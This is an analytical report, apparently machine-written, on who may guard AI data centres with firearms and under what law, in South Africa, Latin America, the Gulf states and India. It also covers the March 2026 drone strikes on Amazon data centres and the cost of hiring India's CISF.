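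When two authorities regulate armed security, a company can lose its permission from one and still keep its guns. In August 2026, police inspectors seized 100 firearms from a Soweto security company whose PSIRA accreditation had recently been suspended. The company had allegedly failed to dispose of the guns, and its storage did not meet the Act's requirements (Mabasa, 2026, *Police seize 100 firearms from Soweto security company*).

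### When may the guard fire?

South African guards have no more power to shoot than anyone else. They may kill in self-defence or to protect another person if the force is necessary and reasonable. Section 49 of the Criminal Procedure Act also allows private people to use deadly force when making a lawful arrest, but only in two cases. The first is when the suspect threatens serious violence. The second is when he is reasonably suspected of a crime that involved or threatened serious violence and there is no other reasonable way to arrest him, then or later.

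Until 2002, the law justified killing fleeing suspects for a long list of offences, including theft. The Constitutional Court struck down that rule in *Walters*, the case of a father and son charged with murder after they shot a burglar fleeing from their bakery. A guard therefore can't shoot an unarmed man to stop him running off with AI chips and justify it as an arrest.

A guard might instead rely on the defence of property. In 1967, South Africa's highest court at the time accepted that a shopkeeper who had been burgled repeatedly acted lawfully when he rigged up a shotgun that killed an intruder. No later court seems to have expressly overruled that decision, but it predates a constitution that protects the right to life, and a company would be reckless to train its guards to rely on it.

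### The restrictions proposed in 2025

In March 2025, the police minister published draft regulations on which guards could have which guns. Guards who move cash, fight poachers, protect individuals or guard critical infrastructure could have handguns or shotguns, and some of them, including those guarding critical infrastructure, could also have semi-automatic rifles. Guards at an AI site might therefore keep their rifles even if guards at a shopping centre lost their pistols. A separate 2019 Act lets the minister declare a site critical infrastructure at the request of whoever controls it. An operator would be wise to apply, in case the final regulations depend on that status.

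The most disputed clause restricts guns in places such as malls, restaurants, hospitals and taxi ranks. Martin Hood, a firearms lawyer, told Dolley that a guard delivering cash to a mall might have to leave his gun outside. PSIRA denies that it wants a ban. In a statement printed in Mossel Bay Advertiser's *PSiRA rejects claims that proposed regulations will impede security firms' operations* (2025), it said that guards who move valuables or respond to alarms could still carry guns in public places, and that most other guards there don't need them. This is reassuring about PSIRA's intentions, but the regulations themselves should state who can still carry guns.

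Other clauses would affect a data centre more:

- A company could not issue guns while it or the guards concerned were under certain investigations.
- Every gun would need a tracking device.
- Armed guards would have a medical and psychological assessment every year.
- Guards would lose some less lethal weapons, including tasers and tear gas, at least for crowd control.

Hood objects that the first clause ignores the presumption of innocence and that a rival could use a malicious complaint to disarm a competitor. A spy planning a break-in could do the same. But under the present rules, a guard suspected of an unlawful shooting may be back at work with a gun the next day, which is why Christopher Thornhill, who runs a security company, supports the clause. A sensible compromise would be to disarm the individual guard quickly but require some evidence before disarming the whole company.

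Tracking is a good idea in principle, but Thornhill says the technology isn't available in South Africa yet. At an AI site, it would also create a live map of where the armed guards are, which would be very useful to attackers.

The ban on less lethal weapons may be the worst part of the draft for a data centre, where guards need to stop thieves without killing them. PSIRA describes the ban as a rule about crowds, but NATSHOOT's *Proposed Amendments to the PSIRA Regulations Act 56 of 2001*, a critical summary by a hunting and shooting association, presents it as a general prohibition.

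PSIRA's main reason for the draft is that it doesn't know where the guns are. Its head, Manabela Chauke, told an interviewer that he could not account for the movement of firearms in the industry because there was no mechanism for policing it. The industry replies that the rules would cost too much. Moonstone's *Proposed regulations 'will severely hamper' security firms' ability to operate* reported fears of job losses and closures, and noted that the minister had published the draft without an explanatory memorandum.

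The draft regulations appear to have stalled. The Sunday Times' *Gun dealers take cops to court over registry chaos* (May 2026) quotes PSIRA describing them as still at the proposal stage. This is weak evidence, because the quotation repeats PSIRA's April 2025 statement almost word for word. The article also confuses the regulations with the Firearms Control Amendment Bill, a separate proposal that the government was still negotiating with business and labour. In *When the state fails to protect you* (October 2026), Cameron was still campaigning against the bill and complaining of a governance crisis at PSIRA. He chairs parliament's police committee and has opposed the draft regulations from the start. A company planning a site near Johannesburg should follow the existing rules and prepare for the stricter ones.

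The industry's complaint about training costs would matter little at an AI site. The head of a firearms training academy told the Sunday Times that training for armed guards could grow from five days to three weeks or more, which she called unaffordable. A small company guarding shops may well struggle to pay for that, but the owner of a building full of AI chips can afford it and should probably want more than five days anyway.

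### Brazil, Colombia and Chile

Brazil brings most of these controls under one authority. The Private Security Statute, Law 14.967 of September 2024, replaced a law from 1983. Security companies need authorisation from the Federal Police, which also supervises them. Owners who run an armed security business without authorisation commit a crime and face one to three years in detention.

A 2003 firearms law also gives the Federal Police control of the companies' guns. The guns belong to the company, and guards may use them only on duty. A company's owner or director who fails to report a lost or stolen gun within 24 hours commits a crime. Because the same force supervises the companies and their guns, Brazil is less likely to repeat the Soweto case, in which one authority suspended a company while another still had to collect its weapons.

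Brazil also lets a business set up its own armed security department with Federal Police approval. This suits an AI company that wants armed guards who answer to it rather than to a contractor or the police. But the guards must be Brazilian, and a site guard's usual weapon is a .38 revolver. Companies that move cash can choose from more weapons, including shotguns.

In Colombia, a civilian superintendence licenses security companies, but the military issues gun permits and a state company sells the weapons. An AI company could create its own security department there too, though it would need both civilian and military officials to cooperate.

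Chile has one of the region's larger data-centre markets but arms far fewer guards. It distinguishes between *vigilantes privados*, who carry guns and generally work directly for the site they protect, and ordinary security guards, who are normally unarmed. A 2024 law modernised the system but kept this distinction. An operator near Santiago that wanted armed protection would have to set up a formal service of *vigilantes privados* and meet the authorities' requirements, rather than just hire an ordinary guard company.

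All three countries' criminal codes allow people to defend their rights, which can include property, but the response must be proportionate, so the codes don't give guards a general licence to shoot thieves. The countries are also parties to the American Convention on Human Rights, which forbids arbitrary killing.

The South African ratios in the table below combine official figures from 2024 and 2025. The other ratios come from Small Arms Survey's *A Booming Business* (2011), which uses older data.

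| State | Guards per police officer | Company guns per guard | Who controls the guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | About 3.5 (counting all police employees) | About 0.2 | Police |
| Brazil | 0.83 | 0.53 | Federal Police |
| Colombia | 1.59 | 0.69 | Military |
| Chile | 1.28 | No count | State firearms authorities |

South Africa has about one gun for every five private guards, fewer than the guards' reputation suggests. The Survey found 0.86 guns per guard in El Salvador. Of the countries it compared, Guatemala had the most guards relative to police, with six for every officer.

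These ratios leave out unregistered guards. The Survey reported between 670,000 and a million informal guards in Brazil, compared with 570,000 registered ones, and between 240,000 and 600,000 in Mexico, compared with 450,000 registered ones. If those figures were roughly right, the authorities had little control over a large part of the trade. Brazil's new criminal offence may help, but only if the Federal Police have enough people to enforce it.

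### How many guns do guards hold worldwide?

The Small Arms Survey estimated in 2011 that security companies held between 1.7 and 3.7 million legal firearms. It had reported figures for only 609,093 of them, in eleven countries. It estimated the rest by grouping countries and multiplying the number of guards by a low and a high ratio of guns per guard, such as 0.3 to 0.8 for most of Latin America and 0.02 to 0.15 for Western Europe. The higher total also includes 600,000 guns for countries without reported data, assuming they had 6 million guards and one gun for every ten guards.

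The reported guns therefore make up about a third of the low estimate and a sixth of the high one. Some of the ratios are also doubtful. The Survey applied the Latin American range to Chile, where the law keeps most guards unarmed. For Colombia, it divided 82,283 guns by 120,000 guards to get 0.69, but elsewhere it reports 190,000 guards, which would lower the ratio to 0.43.

There doesn't seem to be a later global count, and South Africa's figures show how quickly the old one became outdated. The Survey used a 2004 publication's figure of 58,981 company guns. The number had more than doubled to 126,529 by September 2024, according to a parliamentary answer that Dolley cites. The number of guards had grown even faster, so there were slightly fewer guns per guard than before.

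### Where the guns go

South African security companies reported 847 guns lost or stolen in the first half of the 2024/25 financial year. At that rate, they lose about 1.3 percent of their guns each year. A data centre with 20 guns and the same loss rate would lose one roughly every four years.

The police also lose guns, but fewer than security companies do. allAfrica's *Criminal Links of South Africa's Private Security Companies Also Require Scrutiny*, an analysis from the Institute for Security Studies, cites official figures of 138 guns a month lost by or stolen from companies, compared with about 55 for the police. If the police have about one gun per employee, a company gun is between three and four times as likely to go missing. Part of the gap may be because robbers target guards who carry cash. The companies or the police could also be hiding losses.

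Some of these guns end up with criminals. *From police to private security* (Cruywagen, 2026) reports that a police general told parliament in October 2026 that illegal firearms came from private security companies, the police and other sources. The Institute for Security Studies adds that investigators of political killings have linked company guns to some of their cases. Some weapons used in vigilante killings during the July 2021 riots also reportedly came from security companies.

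Guards are sometimes attacked for their guns, but nobody seems to publish a reliable count of guards killed for their weapons in South Africa or Latin America. Evidence on unlawful shootings by guards is also thin. The Small Arms Survey found cases in which guards had fired on civilians without provocation, but called the information anecdotal and hard to compare with the record of state forces. After the 2021 riots, South Africa's Human Rights Commission concluded that security companies had acted as de facto law enforcers without the necessary training.

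### Criminal owners and absent inspectors

A security company is useful to organised crime because it provides a lawful reason to own guns. Vusimuzi Matlala, a businessman whose company had been registered with PSIRA since 2017, is on trial for procurement fraud and attempted murder. According to the Institute for Security Studies, he fitted police blue lights to the company's vehicles through an allegedly corrupt relationship with a senior municipal police officer. In December 2024, police raided his home and the company and seized two R5 rifles, a military type. PSIRA began a legal review of the registration only in October 2025.

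The Citizen's *Murder, robberies and illegal firearms tarnish private security reputation* lists other arrests of company owners and staff since 2023, including one for allegedly trying to sell a gun to undercover police. The arrests show that registration with PSIRA is not enough to establish that a company is honest, though they don't show how common such crimes are among 17,000 companies.

Mary de Haas, who monitors violence in KwaZulu-Natal, told the False Bay Echo that some companies had long operated without registration, "let alone accounting for their guns" (*The implications of new regulations for South Africa's private security sector*, 2025).

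PSIRA has too few inspectors to find them all. Dolley reports one for every 200 companies, while PSIRA's own target is one for every 110. The police are also poorly equipped to track the guns. A court ordered them in 2019 to build an electronic firearms register by 2023, but the Sunday Times reported in 2026 that it still didn't work. In ACDP's *PSIRA must ensure stronger compliance in the private security sector* (2026), an opposition member of parliament said that only 118 of 6,500 learners on PSIRA-funded training had reportedly been accredited, and that the president had ordered an investigation into the contracts.

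### Do armed guards make a country more violent?

Gun Free South Africa, a campaign group, told the Sunday Times that murder had risen 62 percent over a decade while the security industry had grown by 41 percent. But the rise in murder could easily have caused the industry's growth, as frightened people hired more guards. Fidelity, a large security company, argues that restricting guards' guns would increase violent crime, but these figures don't show that either.

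About a quarter of Spain's private guards were authorised to carry guns in 2008, and South Africa has about one gun for every five guards, yet Spain's murder rate is a tiny fraction of South Africa's. Armed guards alone evidently don't produce South African levels of violence. A fairer test would compare sites that have armed guards with similar sites in the same city that don't, but nobody seems to have published one for data centres.

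Lost guns, by contrast, are a direct result of arming guards, because an unarmed company has none to lose. Crime still affects how bad the problem gets, since thieves try harder to get guns where they can use or sell them.

Background violence also affects whether a site needs guns. Gangs in South Africa attack armoured cash vans with rifles, and the same gangs could rob a data hall. An operator there would take a real risk by copying the unarmed guarding that works in Japan, but giving its guards revolvers wouldn't necessarily make its site as safe as a Japanese one.

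### Choosing a guard company

An AI operator in these countries should put more effort into deciding whom to trust with guns than into getting them. Kholofelo Rakubu, a criminologist quoted by The Citizen, says that regulators struggle to tell a security company's formal owners from the people who control it. She recommends checking ownership changes, finances, firearm records and links between directors, and repeating the checks after registration. The operator should do these checks itself, and could also ask for certification under the International Code of Conduct.

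Having fewer guns on site would also help. The operator could arm only a small team at the perimeter, keep the guards who search staff and patrol the data halls unarmed, and count every weapon at the end of each shift. It should have a second security company ready in case the authorities disarm the first.

Under South African law, an employer is normally liable if an employee wrongly shoots someone while doing his job. A customer who hires an independent security company usually isn't liable unless it was also at fault, for example by giving reckless orders. An AI company that employs its guards directly therefore has more control over them but also more liability.

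A security company may have to pay when its guards fail. In *Loureiro* (2014), robbers dressed as police officers persuaded a guard at a family's home in Johannesburg to open the gate. The Constitutional Court held the company liable for the loss.

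## Who guards critical sites in the Gulf states?

Gulf governments provide most of the armed protection at their most important sites. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia let some private guards carry guns with official approval, but a foreign company can't bring in its own armed staff. Neither the governments nor the companies seem to have said who guards the perimeters of the large AI campuses now under construction. Guards also offer no protection against air attack, which is how Iran damaged Amazon's data centres there in March 2026.

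### The UAE's National Guard

Abu Dhabi, the emirate with most of the UAE's oil, used to rely on a military body called the Critical Infrastructure and Coastal Protection Authority (CICPA), which had a coastguard and a land force that protected the emirate's energy sites. Binnie (2023), in *IDEX 2023*, reported that CICPA had become the National Guard. The evidence was the new name on two patrol boats at an arms fair.

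The change also had a legal basis. The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (8) of 2025* (2025), which sets up an ambulance and civil defence authority, cites a 2022 decree-law establishing the National Guard Command. CICPA belonged to the armed forces, whose supreme commander is the country's president, and the National Guard presumably answers to him too. The chain of command between them and the current list of protected sites are hard to establish from public sources. The old list included energy sites in Abu Dhabi, but that doesn't show that the National Guard protects data centres, or anything in Dubai.

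Contractors at Abu Dhabi's oil sites needed a security pass from CICPA. If the National Guard guarded an AI campus and kept the pass system, the Guard would decide which of a foreign tenant's engineers could reach the tenant's machines.

### What UAE law lets private guards do

Private companies can guard critical sites too. The UAE government's *Table of Fees for Services of Licensing Private Security Companies* (2019) lists a licence for guarding a "vital installation", which costs 20,000 dirhams (about $5,400). An AI campus might therefore have private guards inside the fence and soldiers outside it.

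The UAE's *Federal Law No. (37) of 2006 Concerning Private Security Companies* restricts private security companies to "preventive security protection" and bars them from police work. A company needs official approval for itself and for each guard, and can normally work only in the emirate that licensed it. The interior minister may suspend a company at any time if it stops meeting the conditions of its approval.

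Article 16 of that law allows guards to carry weapons if the security authorities agree and both the company and the guard have the relevant licences. Breaking this rule can mean prison and a fine of at least a million dirhams. Companies that move money or valuables may cross from one emirate to another, but the article does not exempt their crews from the weapons requirements.

The UAE government's weapons law, *Federal Decree Law No. 17* (2019), adds a stricter condition. Under Article 17, only Emirati citizens can get a licence to possess or carry a weapon, apart from some foreign diplomats. The authorities may refuse a licence without giving a reason. Article 24 also bans weapons from vital facilities, even for licence holders, except for employees who were given them for their jobs.

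Most private guards in the UAE are foreigners, so few could qualify for a weapons licence. Even a small armed team would have to consist entirely of Emiratis, who are a small minority of the population. Article 19 may offer a way around this, because it exempts people from licensing if their job requires a weapon. However, the implementing regulation determines whom the exemption covers, and it could be meant only for officials. A company would need written confirmation from the authorities before relying on it.

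The manager of a 3,000-guard company objected to arming guards at all in The National's *Security guards to be allowed canes*, an older report on plans to let trained guards use canes, pepper spray and handcuffs. He said the guards lived eight to a room and might use weapons for revenge. Housing guards properly might be a better answer, but his concern about where they would keep guns at night was reasonable.

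The UAE's criminal code is more permissive about defending property than European human rights law. It lists arson and serious theft among the crimes that can justify deliberate killing, provided the defender had no time to call the authorities and no milder way to stop the attack. This defence might cover a guard who killed an armed robber. Shooting an unarmed engineer carrying a drive would be much riskier legally, since copying model weights may not count as serious theft.

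The UAE government's *Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Policy* sets baseline security requirements for organisations that run critical computer systems, and provides for checks and enforcement. An AI campus seems an obvious candidate for these requirements, particularly if government departments use it. As in Britain, though, the requirements don't give an operator the right to arm anyone.

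### Saudi Arabia: one body writes the rules, another has the guns

Saudi Arabia's High Commission for Industrial Security sets security, safety and fire rules for oil plants, factories and other vital facilities. A royal order created it in 1977, and the cabinet approved its present framework in July 2022, according to *Which Entity Is Responsible for Establishing Policies to Protect Oil* (2023), an entry in the Saudi online encyclopaedia Saudipedia. The interior minister chairs the commission. Saudipedia's *High Commission for Industrial Security* lists the communications minister, the chief of state security and the chief of the general staff among its board members.

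The commission became more independent in 2022. Saudi Gazette's *Approval of Higher authorities to give more powers to High Commission* (2022) reported that the commission would take over the military and civilian staff who did its work at the Interior Ministry. It still has the same chairman, who approved a new strategy in December 2025. The newspaper Okaz describes it as an effort to improve regulation, attract investment and build local expertise.

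The commission affects site operators mainly through its security directives, which cover measures such as fences, gates, lighting and alarm systems. The directives are stricter for more important facilities. Operators have to account for them when designing a site, because moving a fence later is expensive.

A separate armed force, the Facilities Security Force, belongs to the Interior Ministry and guards oil installations and other major sites. Saudi Arabia expanded it with American training after al-Qaeda attacked the Abqaiq oil plant with car bombs in February 2006. The force answers to the interior minister, who is also responsible for the rules that the sites must follow. No published statute seems to define the force's powers or list its sites.

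It is unclear whether an AI campus falls under either body. *Higher Commission for Industrial Security (HCIS)*, a business directory entry, lists telecommunications among the commission's sectors, which might be read broadly enough to include data centres. The directory is a weak source, and an operator should ask the commission before starting construction.

### Private guards in Saudi Arabia

The Saudi government's *Private Civil Security Guard System* (2005) requires security companies to be wholly Saudi-owned and to employ only Saudi guards. A foreign AI company therefore can't own one. But Article 3 lets an organisation hire licensed Saudi guards directly, which gives the AI company more control over them. If the regulations require an organisation to have guards and it employs more than twenty of them, it must also set up its own security department.

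The law leaves the guards' equipment to the regulations. The Saudi central bank's 2011 circular, *Rules and Requirements for Contracting with Civil Security Companies and Institutions*, shows that guns are at least possible. It requires banks to have their security contractors supply whatever equipment the site needs, such as firearms, electric or wooden sticks and patrol vehicles. The circular covers banks and doesn't itself license anybody to carry a gun, but an AI operator could use it as a precedent because a data hall full of chips is at least as attractive to robbers as a bank branch.

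Sources disagree about which Saudi law applies. Saudipedia's *Law of Private Security Services* (2025) mentions a new law in 2022, but gives the maximum fine as 500,000 riyals in one place and 50,000 in another. LexisNexis' *News developments* (2025) reported that the Interior Ministry was still amending the regulations under the 2005 law in May 2025, and SAMA's *Law of Private Security Services* (2007), part of the central bank's rulebook, lists that law as in force. The 2005 law is probably the safer guide.

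The 2025 amendments require round-the-clock guards at businesses such as hotels, banks, hospitals and jewellers, according to Okaz. They also confirm that guarding needs a licence from Public Security, the national police. At industrial and oil sites, the High Commission issues the licences instead, according to Saudipedia. An AI operator would therefore have to find out whether its campus is an industrial site to know where to apply.

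Saudi Arabia has a separate regulation for cash transport. Under proposed changes reported by Okaz, each van would have five cameras, and the company would need a control room that could track and stop the van. Crews would send the police a daily schedule of trips. Okaz's account doesn't mention guns, so it isn't evidence that crews have a special right to carry them. The tracking rules would also work well for lorries carrying AI chips.

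State-owned companies may get more freedom. An unofficial copy of Saudi Aramco's *Weapons Management Program* (2015), an internal instruction, describes how the national oil company managed weapons under government directives. If the document is genuine and still reflects practice, a Saudi company close to the state can manage guns for its own sites, but this doesn't show that a foreign tenant could.

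### Qatar

Qatar discloses less than its neighbours about who guards its critical sites. Its Interior Ministry has a department for guarding installations, while the Internal Security Force, known as Lekhwiya, deals with more serious threats. Both answer to the interior minister. It is not clear from public material how they divide responsibility for gas plants, ports and data centres.

In Qatar, a 2009 law requires private security companies to get a licence from the Interior Ministry, and a separate 1999 law controls weapons. It is unclear whether the ministry would let private guards carry guns at a data centre or in a cash van. This will matter more if Qatar's plans for AI infrastructure succeed. In December 2025 Qai, a company owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund, announced a $20 billion joint venture with the investor Brookfield.

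### Who is behind the AI campuses?

Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. It is part of a larger campus that the American and Emirati governments expect to reach five gigawatts. G42, an Abu Dhabi company that also has a deal with Microsoft, is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In Saudi Arabia, the main developer is Humain, which belongs to the sovereign wealth fund. Aramco has planned to take a minority stake in Humain.

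| Project | Builder or owner | Operator | Main users | Who guards the perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI; others not fully disclosed | Undisclosed |
| Humain and xAI, 500 megawatts | Humain, with xAI | Division of work undisclosed | xAI | Undisclosed |
| Humain and Amazon Web Services, Riyadh | Humain | Amazon to manage the AI equipment | Customers of both | Undisclosed |

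Stargate UAE most likely has private guards at the doors and armed protection from the National Guard or Abu Dhabi's police. This is a guess based on the law and on how Abu Dhabi protects its energy sites.

G42 is unusually well placed to get the protection it wants because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, has been the national security adviser since 2016. The weapons law gives the adviser power to make certain exemptions and puts a national weapons office under the Supreme Council for National Security. OpenAI can probably count on the authorities to take the campus's security seriously. But it would find their decisions harder to dispute because its landlord is so close to the state, and this gives the host state leverage in any wider quarrel.

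### What the United States requires

The American government has worried mainly that chips at these sites, or access to them, will end up in China. When it announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, it said that American companies would operate the data centres and that the UAE would strengthen its protections against diversion. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

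The department didn't publish the detailed requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether they cover guards. They could reasonably include staff vetting, chip counts and inspections. Earlier American rules for approving foreign data centres required applicants to describe their physical security, which suggests that officials consider it.

An American export licence cannot authorise anyone to carry a gun in Abu Dhabi. If the Commerce Department insisted on armed guards who answered to the American operator, the operator would have to find Emirati citizens and persuade the authorities to license them, or get the UAE to grant an exemption. The US government could also ask for a say in how the National Guard protects the site, but that would mean asking the UAE to share command of its own forces. Saudi Arabia's proposed data embassies wouldn't solve this either, because they are meant to settle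 whose law governs the data.

### What happened in March 2026

On 1 March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters' *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026) quotes an early Amazon statement that "objects" had struck a site in the UAE and caused sparks and a fire. By late on 2 March, Amazon had learned more and said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that a strike close to the Bahrain site had damaged it.

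Accounts differ on how many data centers were damaged and how many were hit directly. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, wrote that drones or missiles struck all three. ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026) counted three damaged sites in the UAE and a fourth in Bahrain, but said that only two in the UAE were hit directly. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) and AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026) both reported three damaged sites, two of them hit directly. These two reports are the most reliable because they follow the statement from Amazon, which owned the buildings. ThaiCERT may have taken Amazon's total of three for the number in the UAE alone.

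Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reported Amazon's statement that the drone strikes had damaged the buildings and cut power to its equipment, and firefighting caused further damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline. Amazon designs these zones so that customers can keep operating if one fails, but losing two at once is much harder to plan for. The strikes disrupted about 60 Amazon services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

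Tom's Hardware says Iran confirmed that it meant to hit Amazon. That is believable for the two direct hits, but a government at war has reasons to claim a success that was partly luck. The Bahrain damage is harder to interpret because, as AFP noted, stray weapons were also landing in Gulf cities. Amazon could not easily tell whether a weapon had narrowly missed the data centre or hit its intended target next door.

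*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* suggests that Iran may have chosen these targets because the American military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The military didn't disclose whether the strikes affected its work. The article also reports that Iran threatened data centres across the region. In April, an Iranian military video singled out Stargate UAE as a target if the United States attacked Iran's power plants. A company deciding where to train its models should take that threat seriously, since Iran had already struck data centres in the UAE.

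### Why guards couldn't have stopped it

The Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq has been attacked both at its gates and from the air. In 2006, guards fired on car bombers at the gates, and the attackers failed to stop production. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit the plant and temporarily cut the country's oil output by about half. More guards with better rifles would have made almost no difference to the 2019 attack.

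A Shahed-136, a common Iranian attack drone, flies at roughly 185 kilometres an hour, or about 50 metres a second. A guard who spotted one a kilometre away would have around 20 seconds to identify it, aim and hit a small moving target, quite possibly in the dark. Even if the guard hit it, the explosive might fall on the site. Ballistic missiles arrive far too fast for guards to shoot down. A nearby strike damaged the Bahrain site, so a defender would have to stop drones well beyond the company's fence, where its guards have no authority.

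Air defence requires radar, jammers, guns and interceptor missiles, which are for states to operate. A company can strengthen its roof, bury cables and keep copies of its work in another country, but it can't normally buy a missile battery. It therefore depends on the host state both for armed men at the perimeter and for air defence, which may come from a different part of the military. A good relationship with the National Guard's local commander would be of little help if the air force decided where the launchers went.

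Interceptors are also scarce in a long war. Reuters reported that Iran's strikes hit airports, ports and residential areas in the UAE, all of which have a strong claim to protection. A government that has to choose between a desalination plant and an AI data centre will probably protect the desalination plant, and it should. American forces in the region have air defences too, but having an American tenant does not entitle a private data centre to their protection. A launcher beside the campus would help against drones, but it would also put a military target next to the machines.

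Guards become useful again after a drone strike. Broken walls and a loss of power can disable the doors, cameras and alarms that protect model weights, just when firefighters, soldiers and repair crews need to get in. The company should agree beforehand who may enter a damaged data hall and who will escort them. It should also encrypt the weights and store the keys elsewhere, so that anyone who takes a drive from the rubble cannot read the weights.

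## Can a company hire state forces in India?

A company can hire state forces in India if the central government agrees. The Central Industrial Security Force (CISF), an armed police force under the Ministry of Home Affairs, guards a small number of private sites, including Infosys campuses and the Jamnagar oil refinery, and charges the companies for it. As of late 2026, there was no public sign that it was guarding an AI data centre. A company can hire armed private guards instead, but the guards often own the guns.

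### From state factories to private campuses

In January 1964, a fire badly damaged the Heavy Engineering Corporation, a state-owned plant in Ranchi. According to Deccan Chronicle's *CISF at 57*, an inquiry blamed sabotage and recommended a uniformed force to protect state companies. Parliament created the CISF in 1968, and it began with 3,129 people. It now protects 361 sites, including airports, nuclear plants and the Delhi Metro.

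Private companies couldn't have CISF guards until after the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, when gunmen killed more than 160 people at targets that included two luxury hotels. The government wanted to reassure business quickly. On 10 January 2009, a day after an amending bill went to the Parliamentary Standing Committee on Home Affairs, the president issued an ordinance that brought the change into force at once. In *The Central Industrial Security Force (Amendment) Bill, 2008* (2009), committee members criticised the haste but endorsed the change. Parliament made it permanent that March through *The Central Industrial Security Force (Amendment) Act, 2009* (2009).

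### What CISF guards may do

The *Central Industrial Security Force Act, 1968*, as amended, gives CISF members much wider powers than private guards have. They may arrest anyone they reasonably suspect of a cognizable offence (one for which the police need no warrant) that relates to property belonging to the site or on its premises. This covers a tenant's chips in a landlord's building. CISF members may also arrest people who attack staff or who hide in a way that suggests they are planning a crime, and they may remove trespassers.

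A member of sufficient rank may detain a suspect and search him and his bags if waiting for a warrant would let him escape or hide evidence. The force must hand anyone it arrests to the police without unnecessary delay.

These powers could matter if an engineer copied model weights onto a drive. Dishonestly copying someone else's data is a cognizable offence under India's Information Technology Act, so a CISF member could probably arrest him, though a defence lawyer might argue that weights are not "property". A private guard could not arrest him for that crime alone, because an ordinary citizen may arrest only for a cognizable, non-bailable offence committed in his presence, and this offence is bailable.

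The CISF Act gives CISF members no special power to shoot. Like private guards, they can rely on the right of private defence in India's criminal code, which is broader than European human rights law allows. A person may kill to protect property against robbery, a night-time break-in, or arson of a building where people live or keep property. The same applies to theft or trespass that makes the person reasonably fear death or serious injury. The person must do no more harm than necessary, and the right does not apply if there is time to get help from the authorities.

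A guard who shot an unarmed burglar inside a data hall at night might therefore have a defence in India that he would not have in France. That defence would be weak if he could have locked the door instead. Once the burglar was outside and running away with stolen chips, the guard could no longer use the break-in to justify shooting him, and doing so would probably be a serious crime.

### How a company gets CISF guards

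Suppose an American AI company owns a data centre near Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. The CISF Act covers private businesses and does not require them to be Indian, so the company's managing director, meaning whoever controls the business, can ask the force's Director General for guards. The request must show why they are necessary. If the company only rented the building, the landlord would probably have to make the request. In Britain, the company would need the Civil Nuclear Police Authority to apply on its behalf.

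Officials then consider how important the site is and what threatens it. In 2009, the home secretary, the ministry's top civil servant, told the Parliamentary Standing Committee on Home Affairs that the first priority was sectors such as power, atomic energy, space, airports, and science and technology. He thought science and technology might include information technology as a sector, but not "an isolated unit here and there". Major sites in areas with insurgencies came second and everyone else third. Intelligence agencies' assessments of vital sites also influenced the choice. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2019) later gave parliament two criteria, the threat and the organisation's commitment to pay.

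If the request passes, the CISF and the company survey the site together to work out how many people and what equipment and logistics it needs. The ministry must approve both the deployment and the new posts. The Act lets the Director General decide how many guards are necessary, though the company can argue about the number.

The first guards come from reserve battalions while the force recruits and trains permanent staff for the new posts. The company provides the facilities, including barracks, an armoury and a guardhouse, and pays three months in advance. Business Standard's *Pvt sector to pay same as PSUs for CISF cover* reported that private companies would pay the same rates as state-owned ones, covering salaries, weapons, gadgets and vehicle running costs.

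The company still needs private guards. Under the arrangement officials described to the committee, private guards handle routine watching and most entrances, while the CISF protects critical areas and keeps a quick reaction team ready. This suits an AI site because the company can put its scarce armed guards near the machines. However, two forces with different employers have to work together during an attack, and the committee wanted written procedures to set out who does what.

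The company must give three months' notice to end a CISF deployment, but the CISF's Director General may withdraw the guards for any reason he considers necessary. The Act requires him only to inform the managing director first.

### Who has them, and what do they cost?

The number of private clients has grown slowly. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Security Cover to Private Sector Units* (2011) counted six. In July 2022 the government named twelve, according to Lokmat Times' *CISF providing training to security personnel of state security agencies, public sector* (2022), out of 353 sites under CISF protection. No later official count seems to be public. The twelve included:

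- Infosys campuses in Bengaluru and Pune, and Bengaluru's Electronics City;
- Reliance's Jamnagar refinery and its corporate IT park in Navi Mumbai;
- Nayara Energy in Jamnagar, in which the Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49 percent;
- Bharat Biotech, a vaccine maker in Hyderabad;
- a food and herbal park belonging to Patanjali, a consumer goods company.

Nayara is a useful precedent for a foreign AI company, since its large foreign shareholding evidently did not disqualify it. Patanjali's food park is harder to explain, because the Ministry of Home Affairs said in an earlier parliamentary answer that the force was for "core industries". The park may face a real threat, but it is not an obvious core industry. The ministry also said that 2 schools and 75 other organisations had asked for the force, and the government does not publish its reasons for choosing one applicant over another.

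The only published charge seems to be an old one. The Quint's *CISF, With 1.14 L Personnel, Provides Security to 8 Pvt Companies* gives 1,128 personnel at eight private clients and an average of 310,000 rupees a head for 2015–16. That is 141 people per client, which would keep perhaps 30 to 40 on duty at a time, at a cost of:

141 × 310,000 = 43.7 million rupees a year, or about $660,000 at the time.

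Pay has risen since then. If costs grew by 6.5 percent a year, they would have doubled by now, to about 87 million rupees, or very roughly a million dollars. Housing would be extra, and a large AI campus might need far more than 141 people. The bill would still be tiny compared with the $15 billion that Google plans to invest in its Visakhapatnam project. A company that can afford such a site will care much more about whether the government approves than about the price.

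### Private guards with their own guns

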